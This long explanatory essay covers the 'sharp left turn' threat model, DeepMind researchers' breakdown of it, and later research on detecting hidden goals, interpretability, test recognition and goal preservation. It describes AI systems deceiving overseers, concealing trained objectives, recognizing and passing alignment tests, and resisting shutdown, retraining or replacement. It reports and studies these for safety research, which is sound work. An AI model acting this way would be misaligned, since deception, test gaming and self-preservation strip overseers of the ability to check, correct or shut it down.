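# Which alignment techniques would survive a sharp left turn: the analysis by Krakovna, Varma, Kumar and Phuong

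## The sharp left turn and the three claims behind it

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. An alignment technique is any method for doing this or for checking that it has worked. Researchers can only try their techniques on the systems they have, and those systems keep getting more capable, so nobody can be sure that what works now will work later. The "sharp left turn" is a pessimistic scenario in which an AI system's general capabilities increase rapidly and the methods that had kept it aligned stop working. The AI Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* page says that the system's capabilities generalize across many domains, meaning that they keep working in situations unlike those in training, but its alignment fails to generalize.

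The name comes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI alignment. His post of 15 June 2022 is the earliest entry on LessWrong's *Sharp Left Turn* page, which collects the discussion that followed. Part of that discussion took place at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In a 2022 hiring notice, DeepMind described its alignment team's work as preventing AI systems from knowingly acting against their designers' wishes. Members of the team had interpreted Soares's scenario differently and wanted a version precise enough that they could decide whether to change their research.

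Victoria Krakovna (who posts as Vika), Vikrant Varma, Ramana Kumar and Mary Phuong published *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* on 12 August 2022. Part 2 followed on 25 November, with Rohin Shah in Phuong's place, according to the team's list of its posts, *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (2022). MATS, a training program for alignment researchers, lists Krakovna as a research scientist on Google DeepMind's AGI Safety & Alignment team (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI with the breadth of a human mind). Wiblin introduced Shah as head of that work in an interview recorded in December 2025. Varma was a research engineer at Google DeepMind when Filan (2024) interviewed him.

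Part 1 breaks the scenario into claims that a reader can accept or reject separately, and suggests how the jump in capabilities could happen. Part 2 assumes the jump and examines what alignment techniques could do about it. Its plan is to find a model with good goals before the jump, then rely largely on that model to preserve those goals.

### Why Soares expects capabilities to outrun alignment

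In Soares's forecast, a team first builds an AI that generalizes very far beyond its training. The system masters physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less on its own. It probably needs no training on its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. *A central AI alignment problem* distinguishes this from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly redesigns itself to be smarter. Self-improvement is one possible route to the turn, but humans far surpassed other animals' abilities without being able to redesign their own minds.

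Soares argues that alignment wouldn't generalize along with capabilities because good reasoning is an attractor, meaning that many different training paths lead to it. Very different tasks teach overlapping lessons about how to form accurate beliefs and act on them usefully, and those lessons share a simple logical structure. A system that gets good enough at enough tasks therefore tends to develop the same general competence. Soares calls what the system uses that competence for a "free parameter", and he sees no comparable tendency toward the goals its developers would like.

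Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, gives a more mechanical version in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Developers train a neural network by gradient descent, which adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) in small steps to improve its score. If the network holds a false belief, it makes wrong predictions that lower its score, and later steps correct the belief. But a wrong goal may not lower the score. Gradient descent won't correct a goal that produces the right behavior on the training cases, however badly that goal would turn out elsewhere.

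Soares goes further and argues that becoming more competent damages whatever alignment the system had. Staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so a system that reasons better about its goals will also find better reasons to resist shutdown, and a trained habit of accepting shutdown has to withstand that reasoning. A commenter on the post compared capabilities to the Grand Canyon and human values to a teacup. Landing somewhere in the canyon and rolling to the bottom is much easier than landing in the teacup, and a teacup carried down with the system will probably break.

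Soares's evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favored apes for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly success at passing on one's genes, including through relatives. The apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and in their environment those drives served fitness well enough. Humans, unlike those apes, can reason about fitness, but they kept the old drives and invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing. Meanwhile, their capabilities shot up. Soares points out that a chart of animal airspeed, altitude or cargo capacity would show a sharp kink where humans with machines come in.

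That is one case, and people dispute it. Soares mentions the replies he usually gets (natural selection is an unintelligent optimizer, or culture was a one-time windfall) but declines to argue further. Quintin Pope, among others, rejects the comparison with AI training altogether in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*.

Soares invents a company, OpenMind, to show how the turn would look to a developer. OpenMind trains AI systems in video games and simulated worlds, where they learn to pursue objectives that the operators describe in English. To train them to accept shutdown, OpenMind teaches them to let certain "operator-designated" characters remove them from a game. The systems also learn not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, and they answer moral questions as well as they answer any others. The staff conclude from these results that alignment was easy.

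Then a system goes through the sharp left turn. OpenMind had also trained it not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely, and this training carries over perfectly. Avoiding wishful thinking is part of reasoning well, so the attractor supports it. The attractor doesn't support the shutdown training, so the system starts trying to avoid shutdown and deceives its operators where that helps.

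In the story, OpenMind's results before the turn look the same whether Soares is right or wrong. He admits this, and says that skeptics of his model are likely to stay skeptical until it is too late. He names things that could change his mind, such as a real technical understanding of intelligence, or AI systems passing certain capability thresholds without a turn, but he can't specify the thresholds ahead of time, which makes his prediction hard to test.

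Another commenter found a gap in the attractor argument. Accurate thinking, as in science, may have a common structure, and so may coherent goal pursuit, which includes avoiding shutdown, but that doesn't explain why an AI would acquire both at about the same time. The commenter compared them to matter and energy, which are equivalent in physics, although harnessing a great deal of energy has never enabled people to manufacture matter in bulk. Soares's post doesn't rule out the possibility that scientific ability arrives well before coherent goal pursuit, which would give developers a period with very useful systems that don't yet resist their shutdown training.

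### The claims, one at a time

Krakovna and her co-authors reduce all this to three claims, and for most of them they cite numbered items from Yudkowsky's list.

Claim 1 is that capabilities will generalize far, meaning that an AI system will achieve impressive things and also perform well in domains that nobody optimized it for. The scenario depends on this because no developer will train an AI to disempower humanity, so any ability to do it has to come from broader skills. The supporting argument is that general intelligence has a "core", a most effective way of updating beliefs and choosing actions. The authors list guesses about what the core might be, including consequentialism (choosing actions for their outcomes) and expected utility maximization, a stricter form in which all of an agent's choices serve one consistent ranking of outcomes, weighted by probability. Yudkowsky argues that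 without a core, it would be hard to explain how human brains, which evolved for quite different problems, managed a Moon landing.

Two optional claims make the picture worse. Claim 1a holds that capabilities in different domains will all generalize at the same time. Without it, an AI might become very good at biology while it was still bad at deception, and developers would have time to learn from the first before facing the second. Krakovna and colleagues cite Yudkowsky's item 15 for this claim, summarizing it as saying that gains from intelligence are highly correlated. In the item itself, Yudkowsky argues something slightly different, that a fast gain in capability may break many of the assumptions behind alignment at once. He says humans stayed roughly in line with genetic fitness for some 40,000 years of a 50,000-year rise, and then technology, contraception and self-reflection arrived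 in a burst. This supports the idea that alignment could fail in many ways at once more directly than it supports claim 1a.

Claim 1b is that the change will come as a phase transition, meaning a jump rather than a steady rise. Krakovna, Varma, Kumar and Phuong offer mechanisms for this but cite no argument for it from the list.

Claim 2, which is distinctive to the sharp left turn, is that alignment techniques that worked before will fail during the transition, and developers will need techniques of a different kind. The old techniques would fail because they were suited to the old system, while the new one gets its capability from something new or has reached a qualitatively higher level, perhaps just through scaling. Two items from Yudkowsky's list support this claim. The first is that alignment has no simple core to match the core of intelligence. The second is that corrigibility, a system's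 willingness to let people correct it or switch it off, is "anti-natural" for an agent that reasons about outcomes. An agent can't fetch coffee, or do nearly any other task, if it has been shut down. MIRI had looked for a coherent mathematical description of an agent that would let itself be shut down without actively seeking shutdown, but had not found one.

These arguments make Claim 2 plausible but don't establish it. If alignment has no core, the process that improves capabilities won't automatically improve alignment, but some techniques that worked at one capability level could still work at the next. MIRI's failed search is evidence that corrigibility is hard to formalize, though a messier version of it might survive in practice.

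Claim 3 is that humans can't intervene to prevent the transition or to align the system as it happens. They may not notice the transition, because it is too fast or because nobody is paying attention. Or they may notice but fail to make enough progress on alignment in time. Krakovna et al. cite Yudkowsky's argument that the world can't just decide not to build AGI, because chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving and becoming public. He argues that within two years of the leading developer gaining the power to destroy the world, five others will have it, so restraint by the leaders would only delay the outcome. This argument applies to the case where people notice but run out of time. The case where they fail to notice depends on the transition being fast, which requires something like Claim 1b.

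### How capabilities could grow outside training

Soares had cited evolution without saying what would have to happen inside a machine-learning system. Part 1 tries to explain this. Its general idea is that capabilities will generalize far if the learning or reasoning happens outside the optimization process, as human culture developed outside genetic evolution and much faster than it. Steven Byrnes makes a similar point in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), where he attributes scientific progress to people's capacity for autonomous learning.

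The simplest mechanism is an AI that finds a faster way to improve than gradient descent. It might write documents to itself, or search for the prompts that get the best work out of it. If OpenMind's system records what it learned on Monday and reads the notes on Tuesday, it becomes more capable without any change to its weights. The shutdown training shaped those weights when the system knew much less, and it has not been updated to account for what is in the notes. Soares (2022), in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, used this point against several research proposals that July. One was to train a second system to report what the first one knows, catch the first one contemplating deception, and use gradient descent to correct the bad behavior. Soares replied that if the new abilities never came from gradient descent, developers may not be able to correct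 them that way, at least not easily or quickly. He gave much the same answer to the hope that each training step makes a system slightly more capable and slightly better behaved, because that hope assumes all the capability comes from the training steps.

Gradient descent could also produce its own replacement. A network that has been getting by on separate rules of thumb for separate domains might arrive at a general algorithm for learning, which takes over from the old rules and learns far faster than they did. Here the weights do change, at least at the start. But if OpenMind's shutdown training had lodged in one of the old rules, it could go when the rule goes, and what the new algorithm picks up afterwards need not pass through gradient descent at all. (The authors also refer to four internal routes proposed by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, such as a model that runs its own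 search over possible solutions.)

Other mechanisms give a model more memory or more time to think. Developers might give a model a memory in which knowledge accumulates until it reaches some critical point, and the model passes every alignment test before then. Or they might try to deny it a memory and fail, because people use its outputs in the world and traces of those outputs return in later inputs. The oddest example is an input that unlocks a faster mode of thinking, perhaps an explanation of how to reason step by step in some field. The model can then do a subjective week of thinking with the computing power it used to need for a day. In all of these cases, developers train and test a system with a short horizon but end up with one that plans over a long horizon, possibly without any gradient descent step in between.

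### Capability overhang and the sudden jump

None of this has to be sudden, since notes can accumulate gradually. Krakovna and colleagues explain the phase transition in Claim 1b by a capability overhang, in which an AI improves steadily at many skills but lacks one that it needs to perform well in many domains. When it gains that skill, the abilities it has already built up all take effect at once.

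Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and how people train and use it, is their leading candidate for the missing piece. Suppose OpenMind's system could already plan well, but only about its games. Then it works out that it is an AI in training, that the characters who removed it from games stood in for real operators, and that those operators can switch it off. Its planning skill hasn't changed, but it can now plan about its own situation, which is much more important than the games.

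Krakovna, Varma, Kumar and Phuong compare another version to few-shot prompting, in which a user puts a few worked examples into a language model's input and the model performs a task it had seemed unable to do. The model had already gained the ability in general training, and the right input brought it out. They add that a system might discover a better way to use low-quality data and so get more from its existing capabilities.

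For the few-shot case, Krakovna et al. say outright that any alignment technique that works through gradient updates becomes "irrelevant". That seems right about correction, since no update happens between the model passing its tests and suddenly becoming dangerous, but it is too strong as a claim about all training. Earlier updates built the weights that the model draws on in the new situation, and they could have installed good dispositions in the same way that they installed hidden skills. Claim 2 is that such dispositions would not emerge along with the skills, but Krakovna et al. give no mechanism for this in part 1 and leave it to part 2.

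A later reviewer of Soares's post sketched how a network's goals could change as it becomes a coherent agent. The reviewer suggests that early in training, a network may be a loose collection of heuristics that together more or less pursue some goals. A single coherent agent would score better, so gradient descent pushes the network strongly toward becoming one. But the agent would store its goals differently from the old collection, and many different goals would score equally well, so this pressure doesn't favor the goals the network had before.

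## Finding a model with good goals before the jump

Part 2's plan could work even if Claim 2 is true and alignment techniques fail during the jump, because developers would use the techniques beforehand. For example, interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations to learn what it represents and why it acts, could stop working halfway through the transition without ruining the plan if developers already had good reason to trust the model. One commenter inferred that people would do most alignment work well before the jump, so the sharp left turn itself would affect few decisions.

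The plan requires what part 2 calls a goal-aligned model, one that has beneficial goals and can reason about them. Such a model must be goal-directed, meaning that it acts to bring about certain outcomes. Krakovna et al. use "goal-directed" loosely enough to include humans, whose preferences are often inconsistent. The model must also have situational awareness, which they think it needs both to reason about goals and to know that it is an AI in training.

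In part 2, the aim is for a model to acquire good goals before it learns that it is in training, because that knowledge is much less dangerous in a model whose goals are already good. A model that has undesired goals and doesn't know it is in training will pursue them openly, so its developers can notice. If it then learns that people will alter or discard it when they dislike its behavior, it has a reason to behave well until they stop checking. Behaving well in training because it serves undesired goals is called deceptive alignment.

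### Four rules for the search

Suppose OpenMind, the company Soares invented, follows part 2's rules. It finds that its first candidate model knows it is being trained but doesn't yet pursue anything consistently. OpenMind restarts the search, because any goals this candidate acquired later would form in a model that already knew people were watching.

The second candidate pursues its own score at the other players' expense. OpenMind restarts, as it does at any sign of undesirable goals or early deceptive alignment. It finds no such signs in the third candidate, but its measurements suggest that a jump in capabilities is near and the candidate has no good goals to carry through it, so OpenMind restarts again.

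The fourth candidate tries to help the other players, even in games it has never seen, and does not know that it is an AI in training. OpenMind waits until this point to train the candidate for situational awareness. The rule about deception still applies, so OpenMind has to keep checking for deception as the candidate learns that it is an AI.

Each rule starts from something OpenMind has detected, and part 2 suggests five ways alignment research could help with detection or with the search.

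Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report its internal knowledge truthfully. A solution would let OpenMind learn whether a candidate model believes it is in training and what goals it believes it has.

Interpretability could reveal early signs of deceptive alignment. More advanced interpretability tools might also let OpenMind avoid a restart. If the second candidate plans by searching for actions that lead to a high score, and OpenMind can locate the part of the model that specifies "high score", it could substitute a better goal without changing the planning ability. Part 2 calls this retargeting the model's internal search and presents it as something researchers might develop.

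A theory of abstraction would explain which concepts a learning system forms and how they relate to human ones. OpenMind could use it to judge whether the fourth candidate's "helping" is what people mean by helping or a similar concept that happens to match it in games. Selection theorems are mathematical results about what kinds of agents a selection process, such as training or evolution, tends to produce. OpenMind could use them to set up training so that more candidates have good goals, though not to test a finished candidate. Research on capability transitions could help OpenMind predict a sharp rise in dangerous abilities, so that it crosses the threshold only once it has a goal-aligned model.

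The search has to sort candidate models by their goals, because developers can't avoid the problem by picking a model that lacks dangerous abilities. In an interview on the podcast The Inside View, released on 12 January 2023, Krakovna argued that the capabilities behind creative solutions people want also produce creative solutions they don't want. Her example was Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played and no human had thought of. A system able to cure cancer would have some of the abilities needed to do great harm.

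### Why the search could fail

Part 2's first reason for pessimism is that there may be far more deceptively aligned models than goal-aligned ones. A model that understands training has a reason to behave well under many different goals, only a few of which are good. Training may also have inductive biases that favor misaligned models over aligned ones that score equally well. The authors cite earlier arguments for this, including Kumar's on whether capabilities generalize more than alignment, but say these show only that finding an aligned model would be hard and don't give a mechanism by which the search would fail.

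A hypothetical example, not taken from part 2, shows how hard it could be to find an aligned model by testing. Suppose 1 candidate in 100 is goal-aligned, and a test passes 95% of aligned candidates and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 10,000 candidates, 95 of the 100 aligned ones pass, and so do 990 of the 9,900 misaligned ones, so only about 9% of those that pass are aligned. If the test passes just 1% of misaligned candidates, 99 of them pass and the aligned share rises to about 49%.

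Even with the better test, a model that passes has only about a 49% chance of being aligned. OpenMind would also have to train about 52 candidates on average before one passed, compared with about 9 for the worse test. Running the worse test twice gives nearly the same chance, but only if its mistakes are independent, and a model that passes by working out what the testers want will probably do so both times. Improving the search would help as much as improving the test. If 1 in 10 candidates were aligned, even the worse test would yield about 51%, which is a good argument for selection theorems if researchers can get usable ones.

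Part 2 also gives reasons to doubt the tests. Interpretability is very hard, and in 2022 its methods could show how a model stores basic facts but not what complex goals it has. In a forum comment, Krakovna asked whether existing approaches would eventually be able to identify such goals or whether the field needed qualitatively different ones. Predictions of capability transitions are also limited, because OpenMind could know that a jump is possible without knowing when it will come or whether the model going through it is aligned. If OpenMind restarts at every warning, it may discard a model with good goals.

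### Getting a model to report what it knows

A year after part 2, members of the same team tested a leading approach to ELK. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, examined contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed as a way to find a language model's knowledge without labelled answers. Researchers give the model each question twice, once with "yes" attached and once with "no". They record its activations, the numbers it computes internally, and train a probe (a small classifier) to turn these into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that each version is true. The probe's penalty for each question is

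[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to one, and the second pushes the probe to be confident. Burns and colleagues hoped that little besides knowledge would fit this pattern.

Farquhar, Varma and their co-authors proved that a probe can get zero penalty by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question contains the letter z. The probe sets p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when the question contains a z, and does the reverse when it doesn't. The two numbers always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the penalty is zero even though the probe has learned nothing about truth.

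This also happened in practice. When Farquhar and colleagues randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to prompts about movie reviews, probes on DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model fell to chance accuracy (50%) on whether the review was positive, because many had learned to detect the added word instead. In another test, the prompt included a character called Alice's opinion, and the probes detected that instead of the review's sentiment. For OpenMind, a probe that seems to show what a candidate believes about its training might be showing what some character in the text would believe. Farquhar and colleagues expect later unsupervised methods to have similar problems, because tracking many people's beliefs is useful for predicting text. Probes trained on labelled answers did well in their experiments, but nobody can reliably label what a model knows when people don't know it themselves.

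The most promising newer tool describes a model's activations in ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced it at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). One network describes an activation in words, a second tries to rebuild the activation from that description, and training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction.

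In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether such descriptions contain information that a model has but doesn't include in its answers. They asked the small model Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the era of a book or an essay writer's native language. They phrased each question in 32 ways, and the model did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the original text for almost every phrasing, which is progress on a modest version of ELK.

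They had less success finding out why a model had made a mistake. They gave Qwen misleading hints and, when it answered wrongly, used the descriptions to judge whether it would have answered differently without the hint. Neither improved methods nor training past an early stage helped much, and the researchers suggest that activations may hold little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. This seriously limits the search, since OpenMind mostly wants to know what a candidate would do in situations it hasn't faced. The descriptions also often contain false claims, which Bazzani and Mossing reduced with extra training but didn't eliminate.

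### Looking for hidden goals

The closest thing to a trial run of OpenMind's search is a 2025 audit by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal that objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it. This shows that investigators can sometimes uncover a concealed goal, but the audit covered only one model, and the researchers had planted its goal.

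In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with an AI investigator instead of human teams. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or quietly favoring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. The investigator could make ten guesses per run. It found the behavior in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used a helper model to write varied openings for the target to continue. Tools that read or altered the target's internals did worse than this one. Averaged across tools, success ranged from 22.2% to 51.3% depending on how the researchers had trained the target.

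If a missed behavior counts as a pass, 42% of bad candidates passed with the best tool, far more than the 10% in the worse of the two made-up tests. The comparison is rough, because naming a behavior is harder than noticing that something is wrong. When the investigator steered a model's internals toward honesty, the model often falsely reported being misaligned. A developer following part 2's rules might restart because of such a report and lose a good candidate. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviors installed by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own.

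AI Beat (2026), a technology site, reports that auditors examining a model with a planted motivation identified the motivation 12–15% of the time using natural language autoencoders, compared with under 3% using other interpretability methods. The success rate was at least four times as high with the autoencoders, but the auditors still missed the motivation in most attempts.

By late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had dropped fully reverse-engineering neural networks as its main aim. The team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that progress had been disappointing and that most existing techniques struggled with large models doing long, complex tasks. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break activations into a large set of features, only a few of them active at once. Sparse autoencoders helped researchers discover unexpected things,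 including a hidden goal, but often did worse than simpler methods when researchers already knew what they were looking for. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued for judging such work by measurable tasks connected to safety.

The team's main example is close to the danger described in part 2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misalignment rate of 0% in Anthropic's alignment tests because it had become much better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action to pass. When Anthropic's researchers weakened this recognition by subtracting a pattern from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Interpretability made the test useful again even though no one fully understood the model. But the researchers already suspected what was wrong, and they mitigated the problem only partially.

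Retargeting has advanced since Krakovna and her co-authors wrote their analysis in 2022. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a 32-billion-parameter coding model lists of small tasks and found 122 attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that carry the model's next sub-goal. They could correctly identify the sub-goal more than 90% of the time three tokens before the model began writing the code for it. Changing what a wider set of 250 heads read from the task list made the model do a different task about 94% of the time, even in another programming language.

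But these sub-goals came from the prompt, and the model seems to keep rereading them there instead of storing them. Replacing an instruction that the model is about to read is much easier than replacing a lasting goal of its own. When the researchers blocked the 122 heads, the model mostly worked without them, so a developer who redirected one pathway could miss others. Outside code, the readout was weaker and identified the unstated rule behind a set of examples only 36% of the time on average. In their broad survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still consider it unclear whether current methods are enough for the failures that behavioral tests miss.

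### Predicting a jump

The evidence on predicting transitions is cleaner, but it comes from tiny networks. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) studied a sudden improvement known as grokking. A network first memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. Then, long after its training score is nearly perfect, it starts getting the new ones right.

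They explain this as a competition between two mechanisms, memorizing the examples and applying a general rule. Memorizing is quick to learn, but it needs larger weights with each additional example. A general rule takes longer to learn, but the weights it needs don't grow with the number of examples. Their training includes a penalty on large weights, which gradually favors whichever mechanism gets confident answers from smaller weights. There should therefore be a critical amount of data at which the penalty favors neither mechanism.

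This led to new predictions, which they tested mainly on networks learning to add numbers modulo 113. They predicted that a network that had learned the general rule would go back to memorizing if its training continued on too little data, and that the change would come at a sharp threshold. Both happened. They also predicted that some networks might get stuck halfway near the critical amount of data, and at least 6 of 200 runs clearly did.

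OpenMind would need to predict a new kind of jump before seeing it. But Varma and colleagues could predict which side of a threshold a network would end up on better than when it would get there, and they didn't explain why the wait grows so steeply as the data shrinks. The sharpness of the jump also depends on having nothing between the two mechanisms, but they expect large models to have many mechanisms that develop at different speeds. OpenMind also couldn't infer a model's goals from a forecast of better performance, a problem already raised in part 2.

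### Whether good goals can come first

Several commenters doubted that the order in part 2 makes sense. One argued that an AI can't have the goal of "ensuring human flourishing" if it doesn't understand what humans or flourishing are. Before it gains situational awareness, it could have at most a rough stand-in for that goal, so the commenter thought it was important to watch whether the AI's goals stay safe as its awareness grows. The commenter imagined a trading bot that makes money safely because it realizes that money was only a proxy for satisfying people's preferences. Another asked why a bot trained to make money would choose to satisfy those preferences instead.

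The objection is weaker than it looks, because understanding people is different from knowing that one is an AI in training. Part 2 needs to delay only the second kind of knowledge, and in principle a model could learn a great deal about human flourishing without it. (A third commenter complained that part 2 uses "situational awareness" both for this and for the ability to reason about one's own goals, which the commenter thought inseparable from having goals at all.)

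In practice, a language model learns both kinds of knowledge from the same text. Developers usually start by training it on an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the internet, where people discuss how companies train, test and replace AI models. They mostly train it to behave well later. If knowing how companies treat their models counts as situational awareness, the first rule would reject nearly every modern language model before OpenMind had tried to give it any goals.

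A looser reading would count only from the point when the model applies the facts to itself, but even that may not restore the order. For some of their targets, Sheshadri and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations of an AI called PRISM-4, and the model showed the behaviors described in the documents once its prompt told it that it was PRISM-4. The model had acquired these dispositions from the documents before it learned which AI it was.

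This could work in a developer's favor. Krakovna says one of developers' advantages in training is control over what data the model sees, so they could remove text about AI or add accounts of AIs behaving well. But removal would have to be very thorough, and it would make the model less useful for work involving AI. Current models are clearly past this point. Sonnet 4.5 is one example, and Bazzani and Mossing describe another, in which researchers training Claude Opus 4.8 found cases where it appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned. Without drastic changes to the training data, the order in part 2 is probably not feasible for models like these. Developers can still check whether the goals stay good as awareness grows, but the models may know about the checks.

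### The cost of starting again

Even a search that works might cost more than developers are willing to pay. Part 2 calls the extra expense of building a system safely the alignment tax, and it would be large if OpenMind had to throw away dozens of expensive training runs while its competitors kept going. Whether anyone would pay it depends partly on those competitors. In the 2023 interview, Krakovna was fairly optimistic about cooperation between Western AI companies but thought global cooperation would be harder.

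The tax would be easiest to justify when a candidate visibly fails its tests. But developers following part 2 would also have to reject candidates that look as good as Sonnet 4.5 did when its measured misalignment was zero, perhaps while a competitor was ready to release a model.

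## Whether the model would keep its goals through the jump

Suppose OpenMind's fourth candidate passes every check, so the company has a model with good goals that knows it is an AI. In the second step of the plan, this model keeps its goals, with some help from people, while its capabilities jump. Krakovna and her co-authors base this step on the premises that the model will want to preserve its goals and that it will be able to.

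### Why a model would want to keep its goals

The candidate wants the other players to do well. If it stopped caring about them, its future self would help them less, so its present goal gives it a reason to avoid the change, even if it doesn't value the goal for its own sake. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, which is why researchers call the incentive convergent.

The reasoning assumes that the model judges the future by its present values. A model that maximizes the expected total score of all future states, as judged by its present values, has a reason to resist new values, because acting on them would usually lower that score. A model that scored each state by whatever values it held at that time would have no such reason, and might even prefer values that are easy to satisfy. Someone who doubts that instrumental reasoning alone makes an AI keep its goals can still expect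 it to keep them, because people seem to judge the future by their present values and developers may build AI systems that do the same.

Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) found that some language models act to protect their values from retraining. What a model protects may also depend on what it considers itself to be. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open-weight models on short dialogues that defined what the model's "I" refers to, such as its weights, its objective or its preferences, but expressed no wishes or intentions. They then asked each model to approve or reject a maintainer's proposal to replace one of these things. The replacement would not affect how well the model did its tasks.

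Models that had learned to identify with their objective rejected its replacement 8 percentage points more often than the original models did. The increase was 24 points for models that identified with their preferences and 45 points for those that identified with their weights. These were stated choices in short scenarios, but they suggest that developers can influence what a model protects. Developers could also get this wrong, for example by training a model to identify with its weights. That model might resist retraining but let its goals change through the notes it writes to itself, one of the routes to a jump described in part 1.

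### The human precedent

Krakovna and her co-authors support the second premise, that the model can preserve its goals, by analogy with humans, whose values survived the jump in capabilities that came with language and writing. They doubt how much this proves, because values such as relationships and social status may have lasted through continued evolutionary selection, without anyone deliberately preserving them. An AI whose new abilities develop outside training might have no similar pressure to keep its goals stable.

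*Goal Alignment Is Robust To the Sharp Left Turn*, a post from July 2022, relied on the same precedent with more confidence. It argued that a sufficiently safe goal should persist forever if developers can instill it before the turn. It even treated the turn as good news, because developers would need to align only a system of roughly human intelligence, which would then protect its goal from gradient descent. Without a turn, they would have to keep the goal aligned while training made the system far more intelligent.

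Commenters disagreed about the post's claim that human values have persisted through history. One said that people 500 years ago burned cats alive for entertainment and, by modern standards, would have ruined the galaxy if put in charge of it. The same commenter said that choosing love and laughter, which do seem to have persisted, as the test was like "painting on the target after the bullet has been fired". Another replied that most such differences are about strategy, and that people then and now want safety, happiness and prosperity. The post's author later held the claim less strongly.

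The galaxy comparison is more relevant to AI, since the worry is what a system does with much more power than it had in training. We can learn little about that from shared tastes in food or jokes.

*Goal Alignment Is Robust To the Sharp Left Turn* also identifies a serious weakness in the plan. Developers would be trusting a system about as flawed as people are to keep its values safe, and people aren't very good at this. If the system went through a billion subjective years of self-correction in an hour, it might fix all its flaws. A slower turn would give it time to make mistakes, which could include letting gradient descent alter its goal slightly, creating sub-agents it can't coordinate, or misunderstanding what it wants and making the misunderstanding permanent. The article suggests taking the system out of gradient descent once the turn begins and letting it improve itself with access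 to alignment research, but acknowledges that this would be risky too.

### Whether goal reflection comes early enough

If Claim 1a is right and all capabilities generalize at the same time, the model may be unable to protect its goals through the jump. To protect them, it needs goal reflection, the ability to consider its goals and predict how they might change. If goal reflection develops only with general planning, the model will acquire it during the jump, when its goals may already be changing.

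Krakovna and her co-authors expect a model to be able to predict changes to its goals before it has general planning ability, because predicting how your goals could change is easier than achieving them. Many people who aren't generally good at planning can foresee that going to Las Vegas might make them gamblers. Language models in 2022 could also reflect on goals to some extent when prompted, though they lacked general planning ability. Krakovna and her co-authors expect that a model that foresaw a harmful change to its goals would choose not to go through the jump, for example by avoiding new ways of thinking that could trigger it.

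The Las Vegas example makes it look easier than it is for a model to protect its goals. People know gambling is dangerous because it has ruined many others, but a model would have no earlier sharp left turns to learn from. If a capability overhang makes the jump sudden, the model may also have no chance to refuse it.

Reflection could also change the goals it is supposed to protect. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* argues that a model reasoning about its goals could end up in situations unlike its training. For example, a model that had thought its goal was to follow instructions might decide that it doesn't need to follow anyone's.

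### What current models notice about themselves

Goal reflection is of little use if a model can't tell what is happening inside it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted the internal representation of a known concept into a model's activations and checked whether the model noticed. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 performed best, sometimes noticing the insertion and correctly naming the concept. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter open model could also detect these insertions, though the signal was hidden and better prompting greatly improved detection.

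Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that these tests show introspection. They found that models couldn't reliably tell changes to their internal states from changes to their input, so the models may only notice that something is unusual. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tested whether eight open models could tell if someone had altered their computation, and included sham runs with no alteration and random changes of similar impact. None of the models did better than chance, even though the information needed to answer was present inside them.

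Training may help with this. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) trained small models to locate the sentence at which someone had disturbed their processing. But the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the evidence as a whole is mixed. These tests also concern abrupt interference, and a goal that shifts gradually would probably be harder to notice, because the model has no unchanged copy of itself for comparison.

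One experiment came closer to a change of goals. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers. This narrow training made the models broadly harmful. They gave dangerous advice and repeated stereotypes, and their average harmfulness rose from about 0.07 to 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also rated themselves as much more harmful, at 0.62, without seeing examples of their own behavior.

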